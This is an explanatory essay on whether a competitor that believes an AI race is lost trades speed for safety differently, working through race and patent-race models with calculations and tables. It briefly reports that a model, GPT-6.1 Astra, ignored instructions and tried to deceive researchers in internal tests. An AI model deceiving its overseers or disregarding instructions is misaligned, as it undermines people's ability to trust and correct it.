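# Does believing an AI race is already lost change how competitors trade speed for safety?

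## What it means to believe a race is lost

A technology race is a contest in which companies, laboratories or states try to be first to build or use a new technology. In some races, haste endangers everyone, including people outside the race. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried until the first test, in 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The United States continued partly because it did not know how far Germany had progressed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use this case to introduce a problem they expect to recur with advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

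The speed-safety trade-off is the choice between a better chance of finishing first and a lower chance of causing a disaster. How a competitor chooses depends on where it thinks it stands in the race. A competitor that thinks it has already lost is the hardest to predict, because it no longer has much reason to hurry but may not have much reason to be careful either.

### Speed against safety in AI development

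Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tests whether people could misuse it, for instance to make a biological weapon. Testing takes time, and a rival may release first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent six months testing GPT-4. By April 2025, testers had only days to evaluate o3, a newer and more powerful model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The report's eight sources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025) said the testing was also less thorough and had fewer resources. One tester called the haste reckless (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

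OpenAI has also chosen safety over speed. In September 2026 it cancelled the October launch of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, telling Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, that "it didn't quite meet the bar". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it probably gave up an upgrade but kept its place in the race. Days later David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches and since resigned, complained that it rushed from launch to launch with too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

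Pacing means slowing or pausing capability development so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers share a safety standard. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that Pachocki also argued for speed because the world needs much smarter models soon to build defences against dangerous ones. If that is right, some of what looks like sacrificing safety is an attempt to improve safety later.

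Still, the trade-off is real enough that most writers on the subject start from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. But in the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the public may find out that a team has skipped its precautions, in which case nobody adopts its product and the team earns nothing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give a state three options: wait until it understands a technology better, use a weaker version that it already understands, or use the strongest version it can build.

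### The terms of a race

The leader is the competitor ahead in capability, the laggard is the one behind, and the gap (Δ) is the difference between them. Capability covers what a competitor has before it decides how careful to be, such as money and skilled researchers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which each team's precautions are subtracted from its capability and the team with the highest result wins. A laggard can therefore beat a careful leader by dropping its precautions, provided the gap is not too wide.

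The prize is whatever the winner gains by being first, such as a market or a military advantage. Enmity is how bad a rival's safe victory is for a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues value a team's own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 to a team with enmity 0, which does not mind who succeeds, and falls to 0, as bad as a disaster, at enmity 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success. As an example from weapons development, Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to take risks to catch up with the United States, while Russia might.

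Decisiveness is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Performance is capability minus whatever the competitor gives up for safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, because a weaker team may get lucky. They expect it to be high when the technology is a new version of an existing one and everyone knows roughly how resources turn into results.

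### Four beliefs about one's position

Beliefs about a race come in degrees, but four are worth comparing:

- Neck and neck: the competitor thinks the gap small enough for either side to win.
- Behind but able to win: the competitor expects to lose if both sides carry on as they are, and thinks that luck or a shortcut could still change the result.
- Lost: the competitor thinks a rival will finish first whatever it does itself.
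- Won: the competitor thinks it will finish first whatever its rivals do.

People who hold either of the last two beliefs consider the race decided, because they regard the winner as certain. A competitor concedes when it stops competing for first place because it believes it cannot win. But a company's managers may privately believe the company has lost and still keep racing, because investors expect them to or because they know they could be wrong.

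It is easy to run "behind" and "lost" together, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart. Stafford and colleagues compare competitors to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind accept that they cannot win and give up. Runners who are not quite so far behind know that they can win only by cutting corners, and so have the strongest reason to do it. Runners who are neck and neck will rarely cheat, on this account, if a cheat stands a sufficient chance of getting caught. (Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a darker view of close races, in which states that discover they are level cut safety drastically.)

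Strictly speaking, few races are lost before they end. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the best performer always wins, so a competitor can be too far behind to catch up even by dropping every precaution. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the outcome is probabilistic, and even the weaker side always has some chance of winning. Someone who says a race is lost may therefore mean only that winning is very unlikely, and a very small chance may still be worth pursuing when the prize is large.

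### What "lost" can mean

So far, "lost" has referred to a competitor's odds, meaning that first place is out of reach. People also use the word to describe the consequences of losing. They may mean that second place is worthless or, nearly the opposite, that the rival will win and no harm will result. A competitor could hold any of these views without the others.

If a competitor has no chance of finishing first, cutting corners on safety can't help it win. This removes the usual motive for rushing, but the competitor still needs another reason to be careful, such as fear of causing a disaster or losing customers.

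If the winner of an AI race takes everything, finishing second is worth nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and they conclude that it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares of a prize. A competitor that believes this and expects to lose has no second prize to protect by being careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* instead models a race in which all the teams divide the income from the AI market while they compete. A team with no hope of finishing first can still lose sales if the public discovers its carelessness. But the teams divide that income in proportion to their speed, so the same team also has a reason to keep hurrying. The prospect of income makes a losing team careful only if customers reward care more than speed.

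When enmity is zero or close to it, the rival's victory does the competitor no harm, so the competitor has no reason to take a risk to prevent it, whatever its own chances of winning.

A small calculation using Armstrong and colleagues' enmity scale shows how much this last point matters. Suppose a laggard expects the leader's technology to work safely with a probability of 90%. The laggard might overtake by rushing, but its own technology would then have only a 50% chance of being safe, so its victory would be worth 0.5 to it. If enmity is 0.1, the leader's victory is worth 0.81 to the laggard (90% of 0.9), and the laggard is better off not overtaking. If enmity is 0.9, the leader's victory is worth only 0.09, and rushing is the better choice.

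That comparison does not depend on the laggard's chance of overtaking. A smaller chance reduces the expected gain from rushing but does not turn it into a loss, as long as rushing itself carries no penalty and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the chance is exactly zero, the laggard is indifferent, and any minor consideration can decide whether it rushes. So when a competitor says "we have lost", we can infer little about how careful it will be unless we also know what it thinks of the winner.

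### Position, belief and claim

A competitor's true position is where it actually stands, and its private belief is where it thinks it stands. The two can differ enormously. Albert Einstein, who had supported work on the atomic bomb out of fear of a German one, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him from a 1947 issue of Newsweek. The true position was a comfortable lead, and the belief that shaped events was that the race might be close. (When the competitor is a company or a state, "belief" is shorthand for what the people in charge think, and they may not agree with one another.)

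A belief is shared when all the rivals hold it and know that the others do. Both Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which nobody knows even their own capability, each side knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. The distinction matters when a laggard thinks it has lost, because the leader reacts too. The leader may keep hurrying to stay ahead if it doesn't know that the laggard has lost hope. If it finds out, it may slow down, or it may expect a desperate move and hurry even more. Stafford and colleagues warn that laggards willing to take risks may push leaders into taking greater risks themselves.

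A public claim is what a competitor tells others about its position, and the competitor may have reasons not to be fully truthful. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released its model Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. Fortune (2025), citing the news site The Information, reported that OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve ChatGPT. 9to5Mac relayed reports that the next upgrade, GPT-5.2, would come sooner than expected and that OpenAI planned it as a first response to Gemini 3. When the upgrade arrived, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told reporters not to see it as a direct response to Google's model. Fortune (2025) reported on 11 December that she said the code red had helped with the release but that the model had been in development for a while.

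Both accounts could be true, since a company can work on a model for months and still rush the last weeks. Altman's memo is also imperfect evidence of what he believed, because he wrote it to make employees work harder. The delayed projects are better evidence because delay costs money. They suggest that OpenAI's leaders feared falling behind but did not think the race was lost, because they thought they could still do something about it.

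Sometimes a competitor ties its safety rules to a belief about its position, as the AI company Anthropic does in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it now depends on a belief that outsiders cannot observe. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an earlier version committed the company to pause whenever the required safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

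### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that a competitor that believes it has lost will relax and take more care. Economists call it a discouragement effect when a competitor that is far behind reduces its effort because effort no longer gives it a realistic chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which competitors that learn they are far behind concede the prize, and the risk falls. Such a competitor might also bandwagon, or side with the stronger power instead of opposing it.

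A laboratory that gives up on first place may reduce its effort without becoming more careful. It may spend the time it gains on testing, or it may cut its budget and dismiss everyone, including the testers. Whether that endangers anybody depends on whose mistakes can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can, so a beaten team's carelessness does no damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's conduct affects the danger, so what a competitor does after giving up matters a great deal.

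The opposite prediction is that a beaten competitor becomes reckless because it has little left to lose. It gambles, choosing a riskier course because a safe one would probably lose. Gambling requires some remaining chance of success, and it appeals most to a competitor that dreads the rival's victory or expects nothing from second place.

Experimental evidence gives this second prediction some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They found that falling behind made unsafe choices more likely. However, participants did not know when the race would end, so those who trailed could often still hope to catch up, and few can have been sure that they had lost.

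## How the size of a known gap sets the level of safety

If a laggard loses hope, the race becomes safer only if some team then takes more care. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows every other team's capability, that team must be the leader. All the danger comes from the leader, which takes as much care as its lead allows.

### Scores and payoffs

Each team has a capability c and a safety level s, which runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would want to change its own choice given what the others have chosen.

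Safety is subtracted directly from capability, so both are measured in the same unit. A gap of 1 is a lead equal to what a team would gain by going from total safety to none, and a gap of 0.2 is a fifth of that.

If a team's enmity toward its rival is e, the rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to that team. The examples below use an enmity of 0.8, so a rival's safe success is worth 0.2. The teams are serious rivals, but each would still rather see the other succeed safely than see a disaster.

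### The laggard's choice

Suppose there are two teams and the leader has settled on a safety level s. The laggard can do one of two things:

- Concede. The leader wins and its AI works with probability s, so the laggard can expect (1 − e)s.
- Undercut. To win, the laggard must make up the gap by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of almost s − Δ, and since its own success is worth 1, it can expect almost s − Δ.

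Undercutting pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If it goes higher, it invites the laggard to take the race from it. If it stays lower, it runs a risk for nothing. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With an enmity of 0.8, this gives:

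| Gap (Δ) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |

Safety depends only on the ratio of the gap to enmity, so halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the gap. If enmity were 0.2, a gap of 0.2 would be enough for total safety.

The laggard loses in every row of the table except at a gap of zero, where the teams are level and either may win. At a gap of 0.8, the laggard no longer has anything to gain by trying, although it could still win. At 0.9, for example, it could overtake a totally safe leader by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, but that victory would be worth less than 0.1 to it, while conceding is worth 0.2. So in this model a race is decided well before the laggard becomes unable to win, and the size of the gap that decides it depends on enmity.

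The equilibrium is bad for both sides. At a gap of 0.2, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05 (a fifth of 0.25). If both chose total safety, the leader would still win, and their expected payoffs would be 1 and 0.2. Both would prefer that outcome, but the laggard could not be trusted to stick to total safety.

With more than two teams, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the gap between first and second. If teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of about 59% for two teams and 79% for five.

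### A laggard that concedes by mistake

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that is wrong about the gap, but their payoffs are enough to work out what would happen. The result below is derived from their model, but they did not publish it.

If the gap is again 0.2 but the laggard wrongly thinks it is 0.8 or more, the laggard believes that it has lost and would gain nothing by undercutting. It might therefore choose total safety.

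If the leader knows this, it can choose total safety too and still finish 0.2 ahead. The chance of disaster then falls from 75% to zero. The laggard's mistake therefore raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 1 and the laggard's own from 0.05 to 0.2.

If the leader does not know that the laggard has misjudged the gap, it keeps its safety level at 0.25, the right choice against a laggard that sees the gap correctly. The leader now wins by 0.95 instead of barely winning, but the chance of disaster is still 75%, because the laggard's new caution has no effect unless the laggard wins.

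Now suppose the laggard learns the true gap while the leader is totally safe. It can win by setting its safety just below 0.8, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.8, against 0.2 for conceding, so it will return to the race. If the leader has time to respond, it will lower its own safety to get back in front, the laggard will lower its safety again, and the cycle will repeat. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet. If s is the leader's safety, the laggard's gain from overtaking is 0.8s − 0.2, which is 0.6 when the leader is totally safe, 0.2 when the leader is at 0.5, and zero at 0.25. The ratchet stops at that point, with the chance of disaster back at 75%.

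The leader has a strong reason to relax to total safety even though the laggard might discover its mistake, because winning at a safety level of 0.25 carries a 75% chance of disaster. Let q be the probability that the laggard discovers its mistake and overtakes too late for the leader to reply. The laggard's AI then works with a probability of about 0.8, and its success is worth 0.2 to the leader, so the leader gets 0.16. Total safety is therefore worth 1 − 0.84q to the leader, while staying put is worth 0.25. The leader does better to relax unless q is above about 89%.

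A third team that is still competing can limit this gain in safety. If that team trails the leader by 0.3, the leader can raise its safety only to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, even when it knows that the runner-up has conceded. That leaves a 62.5% chance of disaster. In a crowded race, one team giving up may make little difference to safety.

The example also assumes that the laggard chooses total safety when it concedes. In the model, a team that is certain to lose has no reason to prefer one level of safety to another.

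### When the stronger side can lose

In the model above, a competitor with even the smallest advantage is certain to win. *Information in risky technology races*, a plain-language summary by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager of their work, calls this assumption unrealistic. It gives the example of Soviet scientists who were behind but discovered that graphite would slow neutrons in a reactor. They failed to apply the discovery, and Enrico Fermi was the first to use it.

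In their journal article, Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck in through a logistic contest function. Write k for a competitor's performance, c − s. Then

P(leader wins) = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where k₁ is the leader's performance, k₂ is the laggard's and m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. If both sides take equal precautions and the gap is 0.2, the leader wins 60% of the time at m = 2, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

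Outside that limit there is no neat formula for the equilibrium. But differentiating a competitor's expected payoff and setting the result to zero gives a rule for its best choice:

own safety = (1 − e) × rival's safety + 1 / (m × own chance of losing)

If the right-hand side is greater than 1, the competitor chooses total safety. The higher its chance of losing, the smaller the last term, and the less care it takes. Its precautions benefit it only if it wins, so a competitor that will probably lose gives up little by dropping them.

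For very large m, the laggard's safety approaches a limit that Emery-Xu and colleagues publish:

laggard's safety = (1 − e) × min(1, Δ/e)

At this level of safety, the laggard would value its own victory exactly as much as the leader's. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the laggard's safety level is 0.05, which makes its score equal to the leader's, so the leader dares not be any safer. With a gap of 0.8 or more at the same enmity, the laggard's safety level is 0.2, so even a laggard that is right to think itself beaten takes few precautions.

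This weakens the example of the mistaken concession. By this formula, a laggard that wrongly believed the gap was 0.8 would choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 1. A leader that knew this could raise its own safety only to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 60% rather than to zero.

Solving the rule for both sides at once, again with an enmity of 0.8, gives these chances of disaster:

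| Gap (Δ) | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 47% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 27% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 12% | 18% | 0% |

When luck matters a lot, two sides that know they are close take no risks, because cutting corners would improve their odds of winning too little to justify the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer this as a reason leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested in safety.

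The bottom row shows that a gap that guarantees safety when the better team always wins still leaves an 18% chance of disaster at m = 10. The laggard may win by luck after taking few precautions, and the leader cuts its own safety to make that less likely. At m = 2, a wide gap is even slightly more dangerous than a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous on average, but for a particular gap, the risk does not always rise with decisiveness.

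In both models, a disaster is no worse than a victory by the most hated rival. If a disaster is instead worth −C rather than 0, the laggard's comparison changes in the model without luck, and the leader's safety becomes min(1, Δ(1 + C)/e). At a gap of 0.2, a C of 1 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5, and a C of 3 raises it to the maximum of 1.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines a costly disaster with a logistic contest between two states. Each state either pauses, which means total safety, or races with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. In one possible result, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Putting a gap of 0.2, a winner-takes-all prize and the equivalent of m = 10 into the paper's payoffs produces this result when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%,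 but the leader accepts this because racing would add its own risk of disaster. The result depends partly on the all-or-nothing choice, since a leader that could reduce its safety slightly might do that instead of pausing.

### When the loser can cause the disaster

So far a losing team's carelessness has harmed nobody. That is hard to believe of a technology that several competitors test along the way, and Roussel and colleagues add that a state that has lost might go on to build its own system anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the loser a share of the risk:

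chance of avoiding disaster = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

γ is the winner's share, between 0.5 and 1. In the simulations with known capabilities, an enmity of 0.9, and a decisiveness of 5 or 10, the chance of disaster rises as the loser's share grows. One reason is that losers tend to be the weaker side, which takes fewer precautions. The other is that each side bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but shares the benefit, as countries do when they cut pollution that drifts across borders.

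A laggard that is certain it has lost can expect a payoff of (1 − e) times the chance of avoiding disaster, where e is enmity. Its own precautions now raise that chance and can no longer make it lose the race, so it should choose total safety as long as e is below 1. This conclusion requires no tie-breaking assumption.

However, the laggard has only a weak motive to be safe. With an enmity of 0.8, a γ of 0.75 and a totally safe leader, it can expect 0.2 if it is totally safe and 0.15 if it takes no precautions. A modest saving in money or effort, or a small remaining hope of winning, could outweigh that difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that less capable competitors take more care when their choices matter even if they lose, but that the temptation to leave safety to others is stronger overall.

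### What the models leave out

The most obvious omission from the model of Armstrong and colleagues is time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes that model as a static game in which developers decide only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, firms can change speed at any moment, and a leader can pause until its rival or safety research catches up. If a laggard concedes by mistake, the outcome may depend on when it discovers the error. Early on, it can rejoin the race and the leader can respond, but later the gap it imagined may have become real.

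In these models, precautions reduce performance but effort is free, so a beaten laggard never saves money by leaving the race. The discouragement effect therefore cannot appear, and a laggard can concede only by changing its precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if states had to pay for their research, the best choice might be to stay out, as most states have done with nuclear weapons.

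The models also assume that each extra unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount and that everyone knows how well precautions work. In a working-paper version, Emery-Xu and colleagues call both assumptions restrictive. A risk-averse competitor that is unsure whether its safety research will work may do less of it, which makes the race more dangerous. All the figures above assume that competitors know the size of the gap between them, which they don't when they hide their capabilities from each other.

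Finally, a laggard in these models can catch up only by dropping precautions for a predictable gain in performance. It cannot take a gamble that would probably leave it further behind but might put it in front.

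## When a competitor that is behind gives up and when it gambles

The models above don't let a competitor that is behind quit to save money or gamble to get in front. Economists have studied both choices since the 1980s, mostly for companies competing for a patent. Few of their models include a disaster, so they explain when a laggard quits or gambles but not how dangerous that is for everyone else.

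### Why a laggard stops trying

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model two firms racing for a patent. Each pays costs at a fixed rate while it does research, and the more experience it has, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any moment. A firm doing research alone would expect a profit, but if both firms stayed in until the discovery, both would expect a loss. If one starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately.

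The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. Once a firm has enough experience, staying to the end is worthwhile even if its rival stays too. The firm that started earlier always reaches this point first. From then on it won't leave, so the other firm, which would still lose money by staying, has to. Both firms can foresee this, so the one that started later has no reason to pay for research in the meantime.

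The firm that quits may have almost as good a chance of winning as the leader, because luck plays a part in discovery. It quits because it can never become the favourite, and for an underdog the research costs more than the chance is worth. So a competitor can concede because it believes that trying is too expensive, even if it doesn't believe that first place is out of reach.

Harris and Vickers modeled a race without luck in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) and found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the result was less abrupt. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes.

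Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, explains the discouragement effect with a best-of-five tennis match. Suppose that winning the match is worth 1, and that a player's chance of winning a set equals its share of the two players' total effort in that set. At two sets all, each player puts in 0.25 and has an even chance of the prize, so being level is worth 0.5 minus 0.25, or 0.25, to each.

At 2–1, the leader is playing for the difference between winning the match and going back to level, which is 0.75. The laggard is playing only for the chance to go back to level, which is worth 0.25. Konrad gives these stakes, and the standard formula for such contests turns them into levels of effort:

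| Score in sets | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2–2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2–1 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2–0 | 0.014 | 0.0007 |

At 2–0 the laggard still has about a 0.6% chance of winning the match, but it has practically stopped trying, because winning the next set would only lead to more hard sets. The leader coasts too, since an opponent that hardly tries is easy to beat. The players fight hard at 1–1 because whoever wins that set can expect to coast against a discouraged opponent in the next one.

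The effect is even stronger if the player who makes more effort always wins the set. Two level players then together put in effort worth as much as the prize, so drawing level is worth nothing, and a player who is behind 2–1 makes no effort.

In a tug-of-war contest, the victor is the first side to lead by a set number of wins. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that a laggard gives up once the gap is large enough, even before the contest is over. Each win also increases the winner's incentive to win again, so an early lead tends to grow. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports that participants in laboratory experiments get discouraged when they fall behind, but less than the theory predicts.

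A laggard that stops working on a dangerous technology can no longer cause an accident with it, but the leader may not slow down in response. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, divide a patent race into a research stage and a development stage. If one firm finishes its research and the other drops out, reduced competition gives the leader a reason to slow down, but being closer to the prize gives it a reason to speed up. In their simulations, the leader speeds up if interest rates are high, because a delayed prize is then worth less. A leader may therefore keep hurrying after its only rival has gone, simply because it wants the prize sooner.

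Their results are clearer for a firm that falls behind but stays in the race. No firm in the simulations raised its spending after falling behind. If the trailing firm caught up, both firms worked harder than at any earlier stage.

### What brings a laggard back

The result that a tiny lead settles the race assumes that the laggard can never overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a preliminary invention that each firm must make before it can work on the patent itself. A firm that is behind may get lucky, make the preliminary invention first and become the favourite. The hope of leapfrogging the leader in this way can keep a laggard in the race. Depending on the costs and probabilities, the laggard quits at the start, keeps going for a limited time, or stays in unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early enough to drive it out.

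Secrecy can do the same. If firms learn about each other's research only after a delay, a laggard can speed up and get ahead before the leader can respond. Fudenberg and colleagues find that as the delay shrinks to zero, the smallest lead becomes decisive again. So better information about rivals can make a laggard concede sooner, even if its position has not changed.

Prizes along the way can also keep a laggard competing. A tennis player may prefer losing 3–2 to losing 3–0, and Konrad points out that a reward for winning single sets can keep a laggard's effort from falling to zero. But the kind of prize matters, because a patent on the intermediate result, which Grossman and Shapiro consider, would shut the losing firm out of the rest of the race.

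A valuable second place keeps a laggard in the race only if it has to stay in to collect the reward. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), Liu examines a contest in which each side pays a running cost and gets nothing if it leaves early. By Liu's formula, adding a second prize without reducing the first makes the laggard stay longer. If the second prize has to come out of the first, the result depends on the total prize money. If the total covers both sides' running costs for as long as the race lasts, a nearly equal split keeps both in until the race ends. If it doesn't, a single prize for the winner keeps the laggard in longest.

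If nobody is sure what the prize is worth, losing a round to a determined rival can encourage the loser, because it suggests that the rival knows the prize is valuable. According to *Fighting for Lemons*, this can offset the discouragement of falling behind.

Anything that gets a laggard to try harder again also renews the race, which leaves the leader less room to be careful. A second prize has one advantage over the hope of leapfrogging, which is that it gives the laggard something it could lose in a disaster.

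### Taking risks to catch up

A competitor that is behind but doesn't want to quit can work harder or choose a course with more uncertain results. The uncertain course can help even if it is no better on average.

Suppose the final difference in performance between two sides follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose average is the gap. Its standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, is 1. The laggard wins if luck more than makes up the gap. It can gamble, which doubles the standard deviation to 2 without changing the average.

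| Gap | Laggard's chance if it plays safe | Chance if it gambles | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% | 9 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 15 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 14 |
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 7 |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 2 |

Gambling nearly doubles the chance of winning for a side that trails by 1, and raises it from almost zero to 2% for a side that trails by 4. The gain is largest, at 16 percentage points, when the gap is about 1.4. The same gamble would only hurt a leader, reducing its chance of winning from 84% to 69% if it is ahead by 1.

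This table leaves out any harm from gambling. Suppose gambling makes a disaster more likely, and the laggard dislikes the added danger as much as losing 5 percentage points of its chance of winning. The side that trails by 1 still gambles because it gains 15 points, but the side that trails by 4 doesn't because it would gain only 2. Under this assumption, gambling is worthwhile only for gaps between about 0.3 and 3.3. A laggard that is closer than that hardly needs to gamble, and one that is further behind gains too little from it.

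How much added danger a trailing side will accept depends on enmity. Under the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues used earlier, if the gamble adds a 5% chance of disaster whoever wins, a side that trails by 1 gambles if enmity is above about 0.27. A side that trails by 4 gambles only if enmity is above about 0.70.

So a side with almost no hope of winning can still be dangerous. At an enmity of 0.8, the distant laggard will accept a 5% chance of disaster for a 2% chance of victory, because it expects so little from losing the race that disaster would not be much worse.

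These choices depend on how far behind the laggard thinks it is. A side that trails by 4 but thinks it trails by 1 will gamble, hoping to gain 15 points, but will gain only 2. The gamble adds as much danger as it would if the side had been right about the gap.

The table describes a single contest. In a long race, a side that is behind today could be ahead next year, so the case for gambling now is less obvious. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader still chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one. To isolate this effect, Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe*, let competitors choose the spread of their results but not the average. In their model, patient competitors play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

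Cabral and Anderson's result differs from the example above, in which the most distant laggard declined to gamble, because competitors in their model give up nothing on average by taking risks and cannot leave the race. A competitor that is sure it has lost may as well gamble if it gives up nothing by doing so, but the same belief is a reason to stop if gambling adds enough danger or expense.

A competitor that is behind can gamble without endangering anyone else. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), Cabral describes two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, each choosing which kind of ceramic to work with. If they choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them stays the same. A leader that is far ahead is happy with that, because it would lose more from being caught than it would gain from a longer lead.

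The laggard wants the opposite. It is therefore more likely to choose the other ceramic, even if that one is slightly less promising. On average this leaves it further behind, which is the price of having some chance to catch up. (If one ceramic is much better than the other, both laboratories use it.)

The laggard in this example risks only its own progress. Gambling reduces safety when the uncertain course involves, for instance, skipping tests or using a technology that its developers don't yet understand. A laggard that bets on an unusual research idea may take a larger risk for itself and a smaller one for the public.

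### A race in which the laggard can gamble or quit

In Liu's model of a race, each side can use a safe method, which makes progress at a steady speed, or a risky one, whose progress goes up and down at random. A side can also leave the race, but it cannot return. Only the side currently in front can make the winning breakthrough, which may come at any moment.

The laggard gambles for as long as it stays in the race, even if the risky method is much slower on average, and leaves once the gap reaches a certain size. It never stays and plays safe, because the leader could then play safe too, the gap would never change, and the laggard would keep paying to compete with no chance of winning. The paper's title refers to the Hail Mary pass in American football, a long, desperate throw by a team that is running out of time.

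The laggard tolerates a larger gap before quitting when the prize is larger relative to the running costs. The gap it tolerates also depends on how good the gamble is. If the risky method is as fast as the safe one on average, this gap is proportional to the spread of the risky method's results in Liu's equations, so doubling the spread doubles the gap. If the spread is zero, the laggard quits as soon as it falls behind, as in the race that Fudenberg and colleagues describe.

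The leader usually plays safe unless the risky method is so fast that it would choose it anyway. The exception is when the risky method is somewhat faster on average, but not by enough to justify the uncertainty on its own. The leader then starts to gamble when the laggard is close to quitting, because a bit of luck would remove the rival for good and the lead is long enough to survive a setback. So both sides may be taking risks just before the laggard concedes.

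Liu's model includes no disaster, so a competitor whose gamble fails loses only progress. A leader that feared a disaster would have more reason to avoid gambling and wait for the laggard to drop out.

### When the laggard's gamble can cause a disaster

Stafford and colleagues ask when a state will use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. In the race they describe, this gamble can hurt both sides if it fails. They find that the answer depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's existing technology works.

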